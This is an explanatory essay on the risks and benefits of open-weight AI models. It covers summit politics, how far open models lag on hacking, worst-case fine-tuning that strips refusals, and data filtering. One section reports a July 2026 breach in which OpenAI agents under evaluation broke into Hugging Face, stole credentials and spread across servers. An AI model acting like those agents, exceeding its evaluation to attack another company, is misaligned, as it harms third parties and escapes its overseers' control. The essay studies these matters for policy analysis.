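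The July letter does not name China, but Fortune's headline linked it to Kimi, a Chinese model family from Moonshot AI. TechRadar found the letter vague enough to support several readings, but thought the signatories were trying to "get ahead of any potential clampdown" by the American government.

Like DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, the Chinese models weakened the case for restrictions by a single country. If the United States barred its companies from publishing models of similar ability, American developers would lose business and the danger would hardly change.

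This argument applies only to abilities that Chinese open models already have. If an American company published a model well ahead of every Chinese one, it would give attackers something new. The further American developers pull ahead in open weights, the less they can rely on the argument that equally capable models are already available.

Supporters of tighter control cited the same competition to support their case. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models. OpenAI's warning was consistent with signing the letter, since a company can worry about Chinese models and also want more American ones.

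The appeal to national leadership was also awkward for the signatories. Lichtenberg points out that China's president, Xi Jinping, was making the same case for openness and against restrictions. Huang had called Chinese open models "excellent" and once said that China would win the AI race. If openness is good because it gives everyone access, it matters little which country supplies the model, so the letter's national argument also needs the claim that the world is better off building on American models.

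Governments elsewhere may care less about where a model comes from than whether they can keep using it. A ministry in Kenya or Brazil could run a downloaded Chinese model without needing Beijing's continued permission. Such models compete with the offer Kratsios made at Delhi and give the United States a diplomatic reason to want strong open models of its own.

The national argument predated China's lead, since Meta had called open source essential to American leadership in February 2025. Safety also remained part of the debate. The July letter devoted two paragraphs to it, and Anthropic's objections were partly about safeguards. But companies that had disagreed about severe risk in 2023 could now support the same letter because they agreed about American competitiveness.

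### What is planned for Geneva?

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21–22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre in Geneva, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government's two announced priorities are to promote AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

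Neither report mentions open models or published weights. Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, said that technology has the greatest impact when it is "open, collaborative and focused on serving the public interest", but he was talking about technological progress in general. The phrase "safe use" could cover severe risks from open release, or only the everyday reliability of AI products.

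The organisers still have time to add the subject. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. The Swiss government expects the summit to cost about six million francs and says sponsors may help pay for it but must not gain undue influence. There is no public sign yet that Apertus, the open-source Swiss model, will feature in the programme.

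## What does the evidence say about the risks and benefits of open weights?

The best open-weight models now match closed models that are several months older, and anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals. Researchers and security teams have also used open weights beneficially. Studies so far have not settled whether the harm or the benefit is larger. The most cited case, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, supports arguments on both sides.

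### How can researchers assess marginal risk?

In 2023 Peter Cihon of GitHub asked about marginal risk, or what an open release adds to an existing danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that question into a method, which they apply to deliberate misuse by comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. Cihon was a co-author, as were staff of Hugging Face, Meta, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, so people with a stake in openness helped design the test. OpenAI has since used the idea of marginal risk as well.

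The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Showing that an open model can write a fraudulent email is weak evidence that open weights add risk. Criminals wrote such emails long before language models existed, and spam filters catch many of them whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A researcher would need to show, for instance, that the model gets more emails past the filters or makes convincing ones much cheaper to produce.

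Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

In their own analysis of two threats, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown attackers succeeding with open ones. But they found a considerable marginal risk from nonconsensual sexual images of real people. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone, and such images had already harmed people.

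They also cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. That counts against the statement from Bletchley that 2023 models already made biological weapons slightly easier to design, but it is little evidence about later models.

The method has limits, some of which its designers pointed out. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases can accumulate. If each of eight successive releases raised the yearly chance of some attack by a tenth, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the chance would more than double.

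### How far behind are open-weight models?

The added risk or benefit of a release depends on what people can already download, so researchers measure how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one. The research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months.

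Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. Taking over one network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

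On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the network result less weight because it is based on fewer tests.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but was closer overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the most recent estimate, which is dated 16 October 2026 and covers Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

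| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
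| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The CAISI lags are simply the differences between release dates. Because the organisations used different tests, the last row does not necessarily mean that the hacking lag grew after July. AISI also warns that its results cannot be extended to other abilities. A model four months behind at hacking might be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all.

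Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability. Epoch AI compares the average gap in 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of CAISI's results fit this. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, the same as Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. But private testers sometimes rent open models from other companies that may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

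Open models' past lag behind closed models also does not guarantee a similar lag in the future. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American closed models.

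Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems once it has a way in, but not that it could succeed against a well-defended company.

### What does a company gain by withholding a model?

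Suppose a company trains a model with a dangerous new hacking ability and keeps the weights private. If other developers follow at the usual pace, one of them will publish a similar model several months later, so the company will only have delayed the danger.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it. In a hypothetical case, the ability is useful to attackers for two years, and defenders need six months to repair the systems it threatens. Both figures are invented, but the lags are the two ends of AISI's range.

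| | Publish at once | Withhold, 4-month lag | Withhold, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in which anyone can download the ability | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| Months in which defenders are not ready | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Withholding weights removes at least two-thirds of the time when attacks would be easiest, even though it removes only 17 to 29 per cent of the total exposure, which seems to support those who call restrictions pointless. For a danger that nobody can repair, only the first row counts, and the benefit is much smaller.

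The second row also assumes that defenders start work on the first day. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". A company that withholds its weights and refuses to help defenders would waste most of the lag.

A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Researchers did this, not criminals, but the low 2024 estimate for automated work on software flaws now looks out of date. Browser makers could respond by delivering fixes faster.

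Withholding a model delays the open release of similar models longest when the company is at the front of the field. If nobody else is close to publishing a similar model, the delay could last years, whereas publishing would give rivals a better starting point and could shorten later lags. I therefore think the argument that "others will release it anyway" is strong for companies in the middle of the field and weak for those at the front.

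### Can developers make open weights safer?

A model's refusals offer little protection. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a software attack without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Someone running their own copy can remove the refusals, so a developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them.

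Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly tested whether the finished model refused unsafe requests. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

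They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology, with expert material and a web browser, and another on hacking contests. They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

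The results for biology were mixed but mostly reassuring:

- On OpenAI's own four tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three.
- It remained below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

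The hacking version also did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' biological abilities but would not advance them much. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that neither version had reached "High", and the company published the weights.

This was a better test than checking refusals, and it measured both total and marginal risk. The comparison with open rivals probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not retrained the rivals in the same way. But the result is less reassuring because most of the biology tests substituted harmless questions for real weapons work, and better tools might later improve the model. OpenAI was also judging its own release, though it brought in SecureBio for some of the tests.

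A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, argues for filtering the text a model first learns from. An attacker can uncover knowledge that a model has only been trained to refuse to share, but would have to teach a filtered model the subject. Bengio and colleagues, who appear to be summarising this work, report that removing harmful examples can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. They warn that removing them may also damage useful abilities.

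OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text it took from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved. This suggests that mild filtering achieves little, but it does not contradict the more hopeful finding, because about half of the text remained and biology tests do not measure resistance to retraining.

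A model whose training data has been thoroughly filtered may still be able to look up the knowledge it lacks. Earlier work by OpenAI found that web browsing substantially improves models' scores on biological risk tests. Filtering may also be less suitable for limiting hacking ability, because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

### What have open weights made possible?

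The benefits that advocates described in 2023 are easiest to see in research. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues mention studies that need a model without safety filters, such as simulations of online behavior, including abuse. Scientists also need to repeat one another's experiments, which becomes impossible when a company retires the closed model they used.

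Open weights have also helped government testing. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without sending questions to a Chinese company's service. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

But developers can give researchers access without publishing weights. CAISI tested American closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Some research also requires more than weights. Researchers need to control the training data to experiment with filtering it, and they need to see it to study where a model's biases come from. Attackers can also study open models, and Bengio and colleagues note that they may use one to look for weaknesses in similar closed models.

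Open models can also be cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, so its cost is not directly comparable. Lower prices help a hospital test its own defences, but they also help criminals.

There is less evidence that openness spreads economic power. Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to increase competition among companies that build applications, but thought they were unlikely to make the chip market much less concentrated. They estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at early 2024 computing prices. A small company that downloads the models avoids that expense but still has to rent or buy the hardware to run them.

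### What does the Hugging Face breach show?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an attack by AI agents on the company's systems. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines run their code. They then stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models on its website.

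Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first sent the records to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because they were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and, by their account, finished in hours work that would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, this analysis did not send the attack records, or the credentials mentioned in them, to an outside provider. Fortune (2026) reported that the model they had been unable to use came from a leading American company, which Hugging Face did not name.

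Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI called "even more capable". OpenAI (2026) described the breach as an incident during an evaluation, and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. It also contributed to a 23-page account that Hugging Face published later that month, according to Fortune (2026).

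Both sides used the story. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited it when arguing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

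The case shows that an open-weight model was good enough for serious defensive work and was available when closed services were not. This supports the July letter's claim that defenders need capable models of their own. The breach also shows that keeping weights private does not keep a model under control, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though no one outside OpenAI had the weights.

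The Hugging Face episode does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because it is a single case and Hugging Face is an unusual victim, with expert staff, plenty of computers and a business built on open models. A closed developer could have solved the same problem by giving trusted security teams a version with fewer filters. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

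The case also provides little evidence about officials' main worry at Bletchley Park, that people would misuse published weights, because nobody used an open model to attack Hugging Face. But GLM-5.2 was probably useful to the investigators partly because it refused so few requests, and that would also make it useful to an intruder.

### Which claims of 2023 have held up?

| Claim made around the Bletchley summit | Verdict | Main reason |
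|---|---|---|
| People can remove an open model's safeguards | Supported | OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero |
| Open models help outsiders do safety and security work | Supported | Government institutes and Hugging Face have used them for it |
| Open models will not catch up, because training costs too much | Weakened | Most estimates of the lag are well under a year |
| AI models cannot plan | Weakened | Kimi K3 once completed a 32-step attack by itself |
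| Keeping the weights private leaves the developer in control | Weakened | OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face |
| Publishing a very capable model will help people make biological weapons | Untested | Researchers have mostly measured knowledge, not whether anyone could make a weapon |
| Openness makes AI safer overall | Untested | Individual benefits do not reveal the balance |
| Closed control will concentrate power | Untested | Open rivals have kept fairly close, but chips and computing power remain concentrated |

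Claims about misuse are difficult to test, partly because victims may not know which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents, it had thousands of records of what the agents did but still could not tell whether they ran on a closed or an open model.
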